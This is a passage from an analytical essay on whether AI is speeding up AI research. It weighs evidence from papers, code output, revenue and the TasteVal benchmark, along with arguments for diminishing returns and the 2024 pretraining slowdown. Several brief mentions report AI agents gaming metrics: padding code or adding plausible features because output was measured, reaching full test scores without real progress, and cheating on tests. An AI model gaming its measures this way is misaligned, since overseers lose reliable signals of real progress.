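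*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found less sign of progress in ordinary academic papers. The number of AI papers had grown fastest, and their titles and summaries had become more alike since late 2022. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and mathematical theorems had no fewer errors. Authors had more papers each, but mostly because papers had more co-authors. The paper came out in June 2026, before many of AI's best-known mathematical results, and counting theorems can't show whether they became more important. Still, if universities judged researchers by how many papers they published, this is roughly what rising scores without matching progress would look like.

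### More code, but not many more products

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if each line is as good as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Others at METR disagree.

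A study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang shows how large the overstatement can be. It found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads grew even less, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

Some of the loss is probably ordinary delay, because somebody still has to decide what to build, fit the pieces together and test them, and AI may speed up this work less than it speeds up writing code. But some of the extra code may have been written because the amount of code was being measured, like the plausible features that the website-editing agent kept adding. The study doesn't separate these two causes. Releases did increase, so the study describes a large loss between activity and results rather than a stall.

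Revenue is harder to inflate in this way, because customers have to keep paying. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The combined growth rate could have risen this much without any company speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate would have risen as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

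### Choosing the next experiment

Some of the strongest evidence against a gap between scores and ability concerns judgment, which Anthropic has described as one of Claude's main weaknesses. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them. The same separate coding agent carried out the experiments for every model, so a model couldn't do well just by writing better code.

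Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared AI models with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, a pace that would multiply it by 16 in a year.

This matters for Cotra's calculation, where a fixed supply of computing power for experiments limits the gains from extra labor. An AI that learns the same amount from fewer experiments partly removes that limit. But people chose the tasks for the AI, so TasteVal provides little evidence about whether an AI would choose a worthwhile research question or notice that its own measure of success had become meaningless.

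### The case for diminishing returns

Cotra's own figures strongly support diminishing returns. If AI has multiplied research labor by ten, it has only doubled the overall pace of progress. Under the same simple assumptions, going from twice the old pace to four times would require increasing labor from nine times its old level to 49 times. Linch (2026) similarly argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that Manhattan Project physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time needed to build an atomic bomb.

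The reply is that AI labor can grow in ways a human workforce can't. A company can't hire fifty times as many top researchers, but a better model may do the work of fifty of them. Cotra thinks a reasonable default is that researchers will gain more and more from AI as it improves. Whether those gains are enough to keep an intelligence explosion going depends on the returns parameter in the growth equations, and METR's estimate covers too short a period to determine that parameter.

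The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued against a runaway takeoff in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), which appeared on the economist Noah Smith's blog in September, about six weeks before METR published its assessment. At that time, anyone relying on public models could reasonably have seen one jump and no lasting acceleration. Even well-informed participants in the debate had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The new evidence weakens the claim that nothing unusual is happening, but a faster pace now is compatible with diminishing returns later.

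Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects slower progress for a different reason. His *State of play of AI progress*, a response to *AI 2027*, argues that people who focus on technology overrate technical skill as the cause of progress. He thinks intense competition between companies was probably the main cause in 2025, and that building AI remained a very human problem. If so, automating the technical work would leave other obstacles, such as disagreements about priorities and the difficulty of running a large organization. The employee who credited most of Anthropic's speed-up to hiring would probably agree. METR's 80% guess conflicts with this view, but it applies to a later period, when AI could do far more of the work.

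In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel found it implausible that automated researchers would soon solve continual learning. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he says he now expects superintelligence by 2030, whereas earlier that year he would have guessed it would take the better part of a decade. He changed his mind over three months, largely because of AI's progress in fields where results are easy to verify. He also thinks AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months.

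His argument depends on AI research being enough like mathematics for the same methods to work. Much of it is, because its results can often be tested quickly. But the speedruns show that a clear score does not guarantee rapid gains, and AI becoming good at proofs would not resolve Patel's earlier concern about skills specific to one workplace. He would reply that an AI as good as the best researchers could discover how to learn those skills too.

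### The slowdown of 2024

AI progress recently seemed to plateau for a while. For years, developers had improved language models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text. In November 2024, The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that OpenAI and other leading companies were getting smaller gains from this than they had hoped.

Epoch AI's index shows a slowdown among models that did not use the new reasoning methods. Between May and October 2024, the best score rose from 128.8 to 134.3, about 12 points a year. By early February 2025 it had reached only 135.8, about 5 points a year. The scores fit the news reports, but they are uncertain by several points, so they would not establish a slowdown by themselves.

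OpenAI had already shown a way forward with its preview of o1, released in September 2024, two months before the reports appeared. With reasoning models like o1, developers could get better results without a much larger model by using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and letting the model reason for longer.

The slowdown affected one method, but progress in the field as a whole hardly paused and then sped up. Epoch AI later fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause.

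This shows that a flattening curve can be a poor guide to what comes next. A forecaster who treated the limits of pretraining as the limits of AI would have been badly wrong within months. The episode also supports the idea that variety protects against traps, because researchers were already working on another method when pretraining began to give disappointing results.

But this slowdown differed from a stall caused by shortcuts, because developers could see that the larger models were disappointing and had good reason to try something else. The coding developers whose system had full marks had no such warning. People also found the new method, at a time when AI contributed little to research. We therefore can't tell from this episode whether automated researchers would have abandoned pretraining or kept making small improvements to it, like the agents that kept repairing the robot's old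 vision software.

The method that ended the slowdown also made the field rely more heavily on tests, which AI systems can learn to cheat on.

Getting past one obstacle also doesn't show how likely the field is to get past the next. If the field had only a 50% chance of getting past each obstacle quickly, one success would be no surprise, but ten in a row would happen only about one time in a thousand. The field has had other successes, such as the return of neural networks, though that one took many years.

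The gains from reinforcement learning may have their own limit. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training budget, the company can increase spending on it tenfold by raising the total budget just 9%. Once it uses half, a tenfold increase requires more than five times the total budget. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, predicted that progress would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. By October 2026, METR had seen no such slowdown at Anthropic.
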